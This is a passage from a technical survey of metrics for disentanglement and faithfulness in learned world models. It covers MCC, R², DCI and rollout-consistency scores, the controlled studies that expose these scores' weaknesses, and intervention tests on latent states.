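The score ranges from 0 to 1 and tests component-wise identifiability. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains that the type of correlation determines which transformations the score allows. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, rescaling or shifting a coordinate doesn't change the score. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values, so applying any function that always rises or always falls doesn't change the score either. A third version uses the randomized dependence coefficient, which also allows other nonlinear functions of a single factor.

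### R² in two directions

The R² described earlier, R²(z → sᵢ), measures how well a probe predicts factor sᵢ from the latent state z. Its average over the factors tests explicitness. The reverse, R²(s → zⱼ), is the share of the variance in coordinate zⱼ that the factors explain, and it tests whether the listed factors account for the state. Both have a maximum of 1 and can fall below 0 on held-out data.

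Suppose an encoder outputs (x, y, cos θ, sin θ) plus a fifth coordinate that tracks a flickering lamp. The average score for predicting factors from latents is still 1, but the average for predicting latents from factors is 0.8, because the factors don't help predict the lamp. If the encoder drops y instead, and the factors are independent, the first average is 0.75 and the second is 1.

Like any linear probe, a linear regression between latent coordinates and factors doesn't detect linear mixing, whichever one it predicts from the other. If there are as many coordinates as factors, and no factor is a linear function of the others, a perfect linear R² from latent to factor means the encoder identifies the factors up to an invertible linear map. With more coordinates, this conclusion also requires a perfect score in the reverse direction, because the extra coordinates could contain anything.

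### A score for linear symmetry-based disentanglement

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* proposes a score for the linear symmetry-based definition. Suppose that a known transformation gₙ turns a base observation x₀ into each observation xₙ. If the encoder h is equivariant, undoing gₙ in the latent space returns every latent state to the same point. The score measures how widely the returned points scatter around their mean M:

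D_LSBD = minimum over ρ of (1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ h(xₙ) − M‖²

The minimum is over linear actions ρ that give each subgroup its own subspace. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher is worse.

For rotations, the paper approximates the score in four steps, repeated for each subgroup:

1. Subtract from each latent state the average over that subgroup's rotations with everything else held fixed. This removes variation due to other factors.
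2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the remaining points vary most.
3. Turn each point back by ω times its known angle, trying whole numbers for ω, for example from −10 to 10.
4. Keep the ω that gives the smallest scatter.

Averaging over the subgroups gives an upper bound on the exact score.

The grid agent's heading shows what this score adds to the others. If the encoder places east, north, west and south at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a unit circle, the scatter is 0. If it places them at 0°, 180°, 90° and 270°, a decision tree can still read the heading perfectly, and the two coordinates still encode only the heading. But the angle by which a left turn moves the state now depends on where the agent was facing, so the smallest scatter is 0.5, at ω = 2.

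Rotating all the latent axes together does not change the score, because the method searches for the subspaces. A constant state satisfies the definition and gets a perfect score of 0, so researchers also need to report explicitness. In the paper's experiments, methods that did well on D_LSBD also did well on several modularity scores but not on MIG, which is lowest when a factor occupies two coordinates.

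| Score | What it needs | Range | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | Probe importances and errors | 0 to 1, three scores | Modularity, compactness, explicitness |
| MIG | Mutual information | 0 to 1 | Compactness |
| InfoMEC | Mutual information and a linear probe | 0 to 1, three scores | Modularity, explicitness, compactness |
| MCC | Correlations between single factors and coordinates | 0 to 1 | Component-wise identifiability |
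| R², latent to factor | A probe | Up to 1 | Explicitness |
| R², factor to latent | A regression on the factors | Up to 1 | Whether the listed factors account for the state |
| D_LSBD | Known transformations | 0 upwards, 0 is best | Linear symmetry-based disentanglement |

### Early controlled comparisons

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, showed that the choice of score can determine which model a researcher selects. They trained a β-VAE, an image autoencoder with a penalty that favours independent coordinates, in 36 configurations on each of two datasets, then ranked the resulting models with each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

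The team could not use a trained model to check which score is right, because nobody knows exactly how such a model's coordinates relate to the factors. They instead constructed latent states by formula, with eight independent factors and 20,000 samples in most tests.

In one test, the factors were gradually replaced with noise. Even on pure noise, lasso DCI scored above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness, because the few weights that the lasso did not shrink to zero looked like isolated links between factors and coordinates. The random-forest version did not have this problem. Scores based on mutual information dropped quickly even under moderate noise, because the noise moved values into neighbouring bins.

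In another, each coordinate blended two neighbouring factors. The classifier-based score on which Klindt and colleagues' model reached 100 stayed perfect even when the blend was 50/50, because the classifier could still identify the fixed factor from the pair of coordinates that changed least.

They also stored four angles as eight coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each. Random-forest DCI gave this state 1.0 for modularity and explicitness and 0.7 for compactness, close to the 0.67 predicted by the formula (1 − log 2 / log 8). MIG gave it 0.0, and also gave 0.0 when each factor had two or four identical copies. The lasso used only one copy of each factor, so it scored the state as perfectly compact.

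Researchers often can't list every factor in an environment. When the team measured only some of the eight factors, most scores stayed at their maximum, but a few, including Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, fell even though the latent state had not changed.

Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that DCI with a random forest was the best overall choice, although it requires heavy computation and the forest must be tuned carefully. They advised reporting the three properties separately, giving results for each factor, and repeating the measurement. They also noted that rotating a perfect code would lower the scores they reviewed.

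### "Who Guards the Guardians?"

All those constructed factors were independent. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues published a study of what happens when factors are dependent, and when the number of coordinates differs from the number of factors. They reviewed 62 papers on identifiability and causal representations from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

They distinguish four types of data and illustrate them with an electrical circuit:

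| Type of data | Example |
|---|---|
| Independent factors | Separate outside sources set the temperature and the current |
| Correlated factors | A thermostat links temperature and current, but neither determines the other |
| One factor determines another | Temperature fixes the resistance |
| Several factors jointly determine another | Current and resistance fix the voltage |

A circuit that follows these last two laws has four measurable factors (temperature, resistance, current and voltage), but only two can vary independently. A state containing only temperature and current is therefore enough to determine all four.

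The study then constructs nine types of encoder:

| Encoder | What the latent state contains |
|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | Each factor once, multiplied by a constant |
| Nonlinear copies | Each factor once, through an invertible function |
| Linear mix | As many blends as there are factors |
| Dropped factors | Copies of only some factors |
| Duplicates | Every factor, some more than once |
| Copies with extras | Nonlinear copies, plus coordinates that may blend factors |
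| Wide linear mix | More blends than there are factors |
| Spread factors | A separate group of coordinates for each factor, such as its sine and cosine |
| Noise | Random numbers unrelated to the observation |

Most experiments used 1,000 samples and five factors, with results averaged over five random seeds. The researchers defined each encoder directly instead of training it, so poor training could not explain a wrong score. They tested for four properties that a trustworthy score should have.

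If the encoder stays the same, the score should not change with the correlation between factors. MCC failed this test, rising as high as 0.97 for a linear mix when the factors were strongly correlated. MIG also failed, falling from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose, even though the encoder copied every factor perfectly. R² from latent to factor did not change. DCI's modularity had a different weakness. It fell close to zero for linear mixes of almost any strength, so it barely distinguished them from useless codes.

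A score should reach its maximum only if no factor is missing, but MCC stayed at 1.0 when the encoder kept one factor out of ten, because the implementation averaged only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. The study's DCI results are inconsistent. It proves that dropped factors do not affect the modularity and compactness scores when there is enough data, but in one of its experiments the modularity score declined steadily as more factors were dropped.

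R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of one that remained. When it depended on two remaining factors together, no score reflected the fact that the encoder had lost no information. For R², this looks like a limitation of the probe, since a flexible enough regression with enough data could learn the relationship.

Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If s₂ = s₁³, a decision tree can predict either factor from either coordinate, so it may divide the importance between the two coordinates, which reduces DCI's modularity score.

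**Extra coordinates should not change a score.** Only the duplicates met this requirement on every score. As the number of coordinates per factor rose from 2 to 10, MCC for spread factors dropped from about 0.85 to 0.65, although each factor was still fully recoverable from its own group of coordinates. DCI's modularity stayed near 1 for spread factors, but for the wide linear mix it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as coordinates per factor went from 1.5 to 10, which made an entangled state look fairly modular. R² fell sharply for nonlinear copies with extra coordinates.

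A score should be near zero for noise, but MCC was 0.83 for pure noise when the number of coordinates was half the number of samples. The score was high because MCC is calculated from the best match, and some chance correlations are always large. If the variables are independent, a correlation calculated from N samples has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the largest of m such correlations is around √(2 ln m / N). DCI's modularity also rose somewhat, while R² stayed near zero because the researchers calculated it on held-out data.

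Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing scores against those of a random or constant encoder of the same size, and distrusting MCC if the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. They consider MCC, R² and DCI reliable when the factors are independent and the state has as many coordinates as factors. They prefer R² when the factors are correlated. If the state has more coordinates than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing against a state with the same number of each. They did not test discrete factors or encoders with random outputs, and they leave learned encoders to future work.

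### The same encoder with a different score

A short calculation shows how correlation alone changes MCC. Let s₁ and s₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the encoder blend them symmetrically:

z₁ = s₁ + ε s₂

z₂ = s₂ + ε s₁

where ε is between 0 and 1. The covariance of s₁ and z₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation:

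Corr(s₁, z₁) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

By symmetry, s₂ has the same correlation, r, with z₂. Pairing s₁ with z₂ and s₂ with z₁ never gives a higher total, so r is the MCC. Joshi and colleagues include a third, unmixed factor, so their MCC is (1 + 2r)/3. The correlation r is lowest at ρ = −ε, where it equals √(1 − ε²), and it approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1.

Now replace the blend with a 45-degree rotation, so that z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Then

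MCC = ½ [√((1 − ρ)/2) + √((1 + ρ)/2)]

| Correlation ρ between the factors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, symmetric blend with ε = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MCC, 45-degree rotation | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Linear R² from latent to factor, both encoders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each encoder stays the same along its row, but one score rises and the other falls. As ρ approaches 1, the two factors become copies of each other, so a coordinate as₁ + bs₂ becomes (a + b)s₁. It is then perfectly correlated with both factors unless a + b = 0, as in the rotation's first coordinate.

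So the study's general claim that MCC approaches 1 for linear mixes under extreme correlation has exceptions. Subtracting a fixed amount from MCC also can't correct for correlation, because MCC can be too high or too low depending on how the encoder mixes the factors.

### What changes for world models

A world model usually learns from data that a policy collected, and policies create correlations between factors. Suppose a grid agent learns to walk from the south-west corner to a goal in the north-east, so that x and y have a correlation of 0.9 along its route. If the encoder is the symmetric blend with ε = 0.5, its MCC is about 0.89 on data from random positions and 0.99 on data from the trained agent. A researcher who evaluates each version of the agent on the data it collects could mistake a better policy for a better representation.

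Correlated factors can also inflate R². If x and y have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe can predict y from x with an R² of 0.9² = 0.81, even when the state has kept x but lost y completely. Joshi and colleagues found the same effect when they dropped correlated factors, which limits their advice to prefer R² in such cases. Where a simulator allows it, researchers can avoid this problem by placing the agent in states that vary each factor independently. The encoder may behave differently in states absent from its training data, so results on the policy's own data are still useful. If only recorded data exist, researchers can test the probe for y among moments with nearly the same x. R² should then be close to zero if the state doesn't contain y.

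Successive frames also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Suppose a factor and an unrelated coordinate each keep 0.9 of their previous value at every step. Their chance correlations over 10,000 frames are about as large as with 1,050 independent samples. The probe's training and test data should also come from different episodes, since neighbouring frames are almost duplicates.

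MCC and linear-probe scores can fall below 1 for an angle even when the state stores it perfectly. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face any direction and its state stores the heading as (cos θ, sin θ). If the heading's label runs from 0° at east to 360°, its correlation is 0.78 in absolute value with sin θ and 0 with cos θ, so the heading's MCC is 0.78. If the label starts at north-east instead, the best correlation is 0.55. A linear probe for the raw angle has an R² of 0.61 in both cases. Using cos θ and sin θ as the target factors raises all of these scores to 1.

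Some objects also look the same at several angles. Klindt and colleagues note that a square repeats every 90°, while the labels in a standard dataset run through the full 360°. Identical pictures therefore have different labels, so no encoder could recover the labels from the pictures. For a square, the cosine and sine of 4θ are better targets.

The latent state often has many more coordinates than the true state. LeWM's latent state has 192, while a handful of numbers describe the block in its pushing task. MCC matches only as many coordinates as there are factors, so a perfect score is possible whatever the other coordinates contain.

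With 500 independent samples, the ratio of coordinates to samples is 0.38, far above the recommended limit of 0.1, but the noise formula, √(2 log m / N), gives only about 0.15. The ratio is a crude guide because the noise depends on the logarithm of the number of coordinates, not the number itself. The bounds that Joshi and colleagues tabulate for different ratios match a state of ten coordinates. Running the evaluation on random states of the same size is more reliable than either rule.

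A wide latent state can also inflate R² when the regression is scored on the data used to fit it. With 500 samples, a linear regression on 192 random coordinates gets an average R² of about 0.38, even though the coordinates carry no information about the factor. InfoE scores its regression in-sample, but the inflation was small in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, which used 10,000 samples and small latent states. For a wide world model, the regression should be scored on held-out episodes.

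Finally, a simulator's list of variables may be redundant. For example, a robot's joint angles determine the position of its hand, so including both lowers the modularity score of a state that keeps them in separate coordinates. Removing derived quantities from the list before calculating modularity avoids this penalty, and one can still report how well a probe predicts them.

### Which scores to report together

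The table below gives four scores for states built from two independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores are calculated for unlimited data and linear probes, and the MCC is averaged over matched pairs only.

| Latent state | MCC | R², latent to factor | R², factor to latent | DCI modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2s₂, −s₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (s₁, s₂) rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
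| (s₁³, s₂) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| s₁ alone | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| (s₁, s₂, noise) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Every score gives full marks to at least two of the four imperfect states, but the combination is different in each row.

A basic evaluation of a world model should report R² for predicting each factor from the latent coordinates and each coordinate from the factors. It is worth predicting the factors with both a linear probe and a flexible one, as Maes and colleagues did for LeWM. Angles should be encoded as cosines and sines.

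Researchers should report a modularity score, either random-forest DCI or InfoM, alongside these scores. Publishing the full matrix of importances or mutual information is more useful than publishing the score alone, because the matrix shows which factors share a coordinate. For a heading or a two-dimensional position, researchers should treat the components as one factor with its own group of coordinates, and can then omit the compactness score.

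MCC suits claims that single coordinates match single factors, and D_LSBD suits claims about linear symmetries. Testing whether the model's predictions follow the real environment is a separate task that requires rollouts and interventions.

These scores are easier to interpret next to three controls with as many dimensions as the latent state: random numbers, the true factors padded with noise, and a random rotation of those padded factors. If the rotated control scores as well as the trained encoder, the score provides no evidence that the encoder has separated the factors. Reports of these scores should include the correlations between the factors, the number of episodes, and results for both the policy's data and independently sampled states.

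## Testing whether the latent dynamics match the environment

A world model's predictions also need to be tested against the environment, because the scores in the last section evaluate latent states one moment at a time and don't involve the learned transition. A model of the grid agent could store (x, y, cos θ, sin θ) exactly and still have a transition that turns the agent left whenever the action is "step forward". Probes would read every encoded state correctly and modularity would be perfect, but plans made with the model would fail.

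### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would mean for a latent world model to get the environment right. Let T be the environment's true transition, so that sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and let r be the map from each true state to the latent state that the encoder assigns to it. As before, f is the learned transition. The model is faithful if two conditions hold:

1. f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
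2. r is injective, meaning that it never assigns the same latent state to two different true states.

The first condition is equivariance again, with the agent's actions in place of symmetries. Acting and then encoding must give the same result as encoding and then predicting. The actions don't have to form a group, so the condition still applies in environments with walls. If it holds for one step, it also holds for longer rollouts, since each step starts from the correct latent state.

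Neither condition is enough alone. A collapsed model satisfies the first, and so does the encoder that keeps only the grid agent's heading. The second rules out both but doesn't constrain f, so the model that turns left instead of stepping forward satisfies it.

The definition also doesn't require separate factors. Suppose a model is faithful, and m is any invertible function on its latent space. Replacing each latent state z with m(z), and the transition f(z, a) with m(f(m⁻¹(z), a)), gives another faithful model, no matter how much m mixes the coordinates. So the grid agent's separated and mixed codes can both belong to faithful models.

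### Latent rollout consistency

The first condition can be tested without knowing the true states. The researcher encodes the start of a recorded episode, feeds the recorded actions to the transition for H steps, and compares the prediction ẑ with the state z that the encoder computes from the real observations at step H. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider calculate R² for each latent coordinate across episodes and average the results, weighting each coordinate by its variance. Leaving aside coordinates that never vary, this latent rollout consistency (LRC) simplifies to

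LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ ‖zₑ,H − ẑₑ,H‖² / Σₑ ‖zₑ,H − z̄_H‖²

where e runs over episodes and z̄_H is the average encoded state at step H. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, and guessing the average scores 0, as with any R².

The formula is zero divided by zero for a constant encoder. The encoder that keeps only the heading is a bigger problem because it can score 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore report probe results alongside LRC, although they note that good decoding doesn't prove injectivity.

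The weighting can also hide errors. If velocity accounts for 3% of the latent variance, a transition that always predicts the average velocity but predicts everything else perfectly over one step scores 97%. LRC also gives a separated code and a rotated version of it the same score, because rotating the latent space doesn't change any of the distances in the formula.

### Three systems on three simple tasks

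Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright. In CartPole, the agent does the same by pushing a cart, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Each task's full state can be described with three to six numbers. They trained each system on each task from the true state and, separately, from images, with four random seeds per setup, for a total of 72 models.

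The LRC measurements used 1,000 episodes per task, each 100 steps long, with randomly varying forces as actions. DreamerV3's transition is random, so its prediction was taken as the average of 500 sampled rollouts. Reward was measured on a separate set of episodes.

With image inputs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Models trained on true states predicted better, but their accuracy also fell as the horizon grew.

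To find out why images were harder, the researchers used small neural networks to decode the true state from the latent states. They reported each error as a percentage of the error from a shuffled-label control. Errors for positions and angles were 0–7% in most conditions, while errors for velocities, which no single image shows, were 3–22%.

The next experiment supplied the missing velocities. On CartPole, the team retrained the image models with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. The transition received no further velocities during a rollout. They also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM that saw one image at a time instead of three. The table gives LRC after 10 steps, with the velocity-decoding error in brackets, both in per cent:

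| Encoder's input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 (2.3) | 97.4 (1.2) | 100.0 (0.7) |
| Images | 63.8 (9.5) | 29.6 (11.5) | 96.7 (10.2) |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9 (8.1) | 80.8 (1.9) | 99.6 (1.3) |
| One image | Not tested | 27.7 (130.6) | 79.4 (130.4) |
| One image and true velocities | Not tested | 79.5 (1.8) | 99.3 (1.3) |

Missing velocity information explains much of TD-MPC2's problem. Adding velocities didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because they reached only the part of the network that processes observations, not the part that makes predictions.

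LeWM's result with one image shows that LRC alone can't establish whether a latent state is faithful. The model scored 79.4% even though its latent state held no usable velocity. The test episodes start almost at rest, and 10 steps last only 0.2 seconds, so the cart and pole had probably not moved far. Comparing the score with that of a model that predicts no change, as the researchers did elsewhere, guards against mistaking a lack of movement for accurate dynamics.

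More accurate rollouts did not reliably lead to higher rewards. With one image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 reached a reward of 865 with an LRC of 5.0% after 30 steps, while LeWM reached only 195 with an LRC of 94.4%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 may make up for errors in the transition model. LeWM has neither network, so its plans depend on the rollouts. The swing also lasts longer than the 0.6 seconds covered by 30 steps.

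According to the paper's abstract, none of the systems solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. The version of LeWM trained on true states appears to be an exception, with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757. However, the researchers aided its planning by scoring its plans with a decoder they had trained on true simulator states, which worked better than using distances in latent space.

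### Failures that probes or rewards miss

Trained models can have several faults at once. To study each fault separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true CartPole simulator, as in the noise test described earlier, and added noise to one part at a time, at 15 levels.

| What they damaged | Linear probe | Flexible probe | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, with the true state as the latent state | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
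| Transition, with a nonlinear mix of the true state | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Encoder, with an exact transition | Stays high | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first case, no probe can detect the fault, because the states themselves are correct. In the third, a small encoding error grows during the rollout and ruins the prediction. The reward can still be high, presumably because the planner starts again from a new observation before the error has grown.

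In the mixing experiment described earlier, LeWM learned the dynamics with one mixing layer but not with two. Each layer is a 5 × 5 matrix, and the nonlinear functions sit between successive matrices, so one layer is a purely linear mix. LeWM could therefore learn the dynamics when every input blended all five state variables, but failed once the first nonlinearity was added. Its position-decoding error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, and someone evaluating the model with a probe might consider both results excellent.

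In *world2vec*, a follow-up from the same group, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) show that this failure isn't inevitable. They trained small models on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one, with a transition that predicts the rate at which the latent state changes. Even with five mixing layers, these models earned about 700 out of 1,000 on CartPole, compared with 850 for one layer. Their one-step baselines stayed at 200–300.

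With image inputs, the longer training rollouts raised LRC at a one-second horizon, averaged over the three tasks, from 37–51% to 96–98%. The models then solved Pendulum and Reacher but not CartPole, where their best average reward was 232 despite an LRC of 97.7%.

One of their comparisons shows that one condition of faithfulness can improve without the other. In the version that pushes latent states towards a Gaussian, lengthening the training rollouts from 1 step to 40 raised LRC on CartPole from 0 to 88.9%. The share of the true state's variance that a neural-network probe could recover barely changed, from 38.4% to 38.9%. The model became much better at predicting its latent state, but that state still lacked most of the information about the true state.

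Schmidt and colleagues therefore add a retrieval test. They place the encoding of the true future observation among 512 others and count how often it is the nearest to the predicted state. An encoder that gives many observations nearly the same code does badly, because many wrong encodings are also close to the predicted state. On CartPole, models with an LRC above 94% had a retrieval accuracy of only about 40%. If the true states are known, the researchers can also fit a linear map from latent states to true states, apply it to the rollout, and compare the result with the real trajectory.

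LRC also depends on the test data. LeWM trained on its original Reacher dataset had an LRC of 0 on Schmidt and colleagues' test episodes, but it reached 81.6% of goals set 25 steps ahead. When they trained LeWM on their own data, its LRC was 95.2%, but it reached 14.7% of the goals.

### A factor can be readable and unused

Even if a model passes these tests and a probe finds a direction in its latent space that encodes a factor, the transition function may not use that direction. Testing this requires changing the latent state along the direction and measuring how the prediction changes, if at all.

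Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network only to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed. The pendulum's energy depends on its angle and speed, but a network can predict the next angle and speed without calculating energy. A linear probe still recovered energy from the network's hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h(s) is the hidden activity for state s, their intervention takes a second state s′ and computes

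h_new = h(s) + u (u·h(s′) − u·h(s))

This replaces the amount of "energy" in the first state with the amount in the second and leaves all other directions alone. The network then makes its prediction from the altered activity. If it relied on this direction, the change in its output should correlate with the difference in energy between the two states. The correlation was −0.01, and the effect was smaller than that of a random direction. A direction fitted to shuffled labels also had no effect.

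They then trained a new output on the same frozen hidden layer to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which is determined by its energy. The correlation for this output was 0.97, so the intervention could detect a direction that an output used. Liao and Cao acknowledge that it may miss a factor that the network stores in several directions, since overwriting one copy leaves the others intact.

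Other probe directions do affect a model's output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) shifted the activations of three video-generating models along a direction that a probe had associated with rightward motion. Objects that would have rolled left often rolled right. As a control, the paper shifted activations along the leftward direction.

For planning, a change in the model must have the same effect as the corresponding change in the environment, not just some effect. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovered or Memorized?* with 35 TD-MPC2 models of a pendulum. They first compared ordinary rollouts with simple alternatives, including one that looks up the most similar recorded observation. TD-MPC2 did significantly better in six of seven training configurations over 10 steps, but in none over 25 steps.

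They then replaced part of the latent state with the corresponding part from another state, and compared the change in the model's prediction, Δŷ, with the change in a simulated pendulum, Δy:

relative error = ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖

A model that didn't respond at all would score 1. The seven configurations did worse, averaging between 1.29 and 1.61 after 10 steps. Part of this error may come from the test itself. Francisco and colleagues used a linear map to convert latent states back into observations and tested unusually fast swings outside the training data. The relevant dynamics could also lie outside the part of the state they replaced.

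### Changing a velocity inside a recurrent model

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a harder test of whether a model can produce the right future after one velocity inside it is changed once, without further intervention. The environment contains two discs that collide in a square arena. The model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and receives noisy positions and velocities, not images. Its training data included pairs of trajectories that were identical until one disc's velocity changed.

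The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 1,024 training cases. For each, let the model observe the original situation and, separately, the same situation with one velocity component altered. Subtract the first latent state from the second.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Fit a linear map, plus a constant, that takes the discs' true state and the requested change in velocity and returns an amount to add along each direction.
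4. In a new case, add the resulting patch to the latent state once. Let the model run for 12 steps with no new observations, and compare its decoded trajectory with a simulation of the requested change.

Before testing any patches, they checked that the models could predict the altered future when observing the new velocity directly. They then tried patches with different numbers of directions. One or two directions were too few. Four was the smallest number they tried that met their criteria, which required success in at least two of three models, both in cases without a collision and in cases with one.

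They fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained models, fitting new directions for each. Two passed. The third succeeded in 97% of the collision cases but only 71% of the others, short of the required 80%.

To check that the effect depended on the specific patch, Liu and Chen also tried leaving the state alone, adding a random patch of the same size, patching the wrong disc and patching at the wrong time. None of these produced the requested future. They had fitted the map only to single changes, but it also worked for requests that changed both velocity components of one disc, succeeding in about 90% of these cases in models trained without such double changes.

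The same controls showed that the intervention failed when the researchers tried to patch positions instead of velocities. The patched rollouts met the basic accuracy criterion in all three models, but so did rollouts with a random patch or no patch. The target may have been too easy to hit, because the requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in an arena where the discs' centres can range over 9.5 units.

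### Where the change goes

In two of the three models, the directions that worked when the model had just observed step 7 also worked, without refitting, when it had just observed step 5, 6, 8 or 9. This shows that these two models take in velocity in a similar way at nearby times, but not that the velocity stays in those directions during a rollout.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the patch through the rollout. After k steps, they subtracted the unpatched latent state from the patched one and called the difference δₖ. If the columns of U are the four original directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the share of the difference that remains in them is

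‖U Uᵀ δₖ‖² / ‖δₖ‖²

This share starts at 100%. In the three models, it fell to between 0.8% and 13.7% after one step and was between 1.4% and 10.6% after 12 steps. Four random directions out of 192 would capture about 2% on average.

Even in a perfectly disentangled state, a change along one direction should partly move into others. Suppose a state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and each step adds v to p. Increasing v by 1 changes the state by (0, 1) at first, then by (1, 1) after one step and (2, 1) after two. The velocity direction's share of the squared length of this change falls from 1 to 1/2 and then 1/5, because a disc with a different velocity reaches a different position.

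However, ordinary motion can't explain how quickly the difference leaves the velocity directions in Chen and Liu's models. Their simulator advances by 0.25 time units per step. If the latent state simply held the positions and velocities, scaled as in their data, about 99% of the difference would remain in the velocity directions after one step without a collision, and 37% after 12. The difference leaves much faster than that, which suggests that the model represents velocity differently just after an observation than while predicting.

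The change was still orderly. At each step, the Jacobian J of the transition, a matrix of its partial derivatives, gives the effect of a small change in the latent state on the next state. Chen and Liu multiplied the four directions by the successive Jacobians along the unpatched rollout:

Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ J₀ U

The four-dimensional space spanned by the columns of Uₖ captured 87–97% of the difference after one step and 88–98% after 12 steps. In the simple example above, the same calculation gives the direction (k, 1), which captures the entire difference.

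To check that this part of the difference mattered, the researchers replaced the real patched state partway through with the unpatched state plus the Jacobians' prediction of the difference, then let the model continue. In nine models, this restart typically kept between 74% and 103% of the patch's improvement. An LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, gave similar results with six directions, although there the researchers built the patch from the model's own response to the altered observation. However, a single linear approximation at the unpatched state had typical errors of 19–116% when predicting the full patch's effect on the next eight steps.

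A probe fit to encoded states may also misread predicted ones, so researchers should test it at several points in a rollout. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, propose a test of this kind for actions. They train one probe to recover the action from two successive encoded states, and another to recover it from an encoded state and the model's prediction of the next. They then score each probe on both kinds of pair. Because the transition receives the action as an input, its predictions can contain a trace of the action that real encoded states lack. If they do, the second probe does well on pairs with a predicted state but badly on pairs of encoded states. Across three planning tasks, Chen and colleagues found that how well a probe could recover actions from pairs of encoded states tracked planning success much better than prediction error did.

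### What these interventions leave untested

Liu and Chen's patches are selective, since they change one disc's velocity and leave the rest of the scene to follow the simulator. A disentangled state should allow this, but selectivity alone doesn't show that the state is disentangled. The environment has four velocity components and the patch uses four directions, but Liu and Chen don't match individual directions to components. Their test couldn't reveal such a match, because rotating the four directions within the space they span, and adjusting the amount of each to compensate, produces exactly the same patch.

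A test of separation would change one coordinate or group of coordinates, leave the others fixed, and compare the rollout with a simulation in which only one factor had changed. The simulation is needed because changing one factor can affect others later in the environment itself, as velocity affects position.

The test would also have to start from many states. In the grid agent's mixed code, the coordinate a is the agent's distance from the centre in the direction it faces. Adding 1 to a moves an east-facing agent one square east and changes nothing else, but it moves a north-facing agent one square north. A researcher who tested only east-facing agents would wrongly conclude that a stores x.

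## Why the smallest sufficient state need not be readable

Delliaux and colleagues want a representation to be "minimal yet sufficient" so that it generalises well. Removing needless information also helps make a state readable, because it leaves less to inspect, but it doesn't determine which coordinates carry the information that remains.

A latent state is sufficient for a target, such as future rewards, if it predicts the target as accurately as the whole history does. Histories that lead to different predictions must therefore have different latent states. A sufficient state is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient state, which means that all histories leading to the same prediction share one latent state.

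### Observations, rewards and values

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, define sufficiency for three targets:

| Target | What the latent state must determine for each action |
|---|---|
| Future observations | The expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation; together with that observation, it must also determine the next latent state |
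| Rewards and transitions | The expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state |
| Value alone | Q*(h, a), the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then acts as well as possible |

In symbols, the conditions for rewards and transitions are

E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = R(zₜ, aₜ)

P(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

where R is some function of the latent state and the action. Ni and colleagues prove that a state sufficient for observations is also sufficient for rewards and transitions, and that a state sufficient for rewards and transitions is also sufficient for value. Neither converse holds.

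Suppose the grid agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the central square, which ends the episode, and an overhead camera shows its square and heading. The agent can occupy any of the 24 other squares with any of four headings, which makes 96 situations. A state must distinguish all 96 to predict the images.

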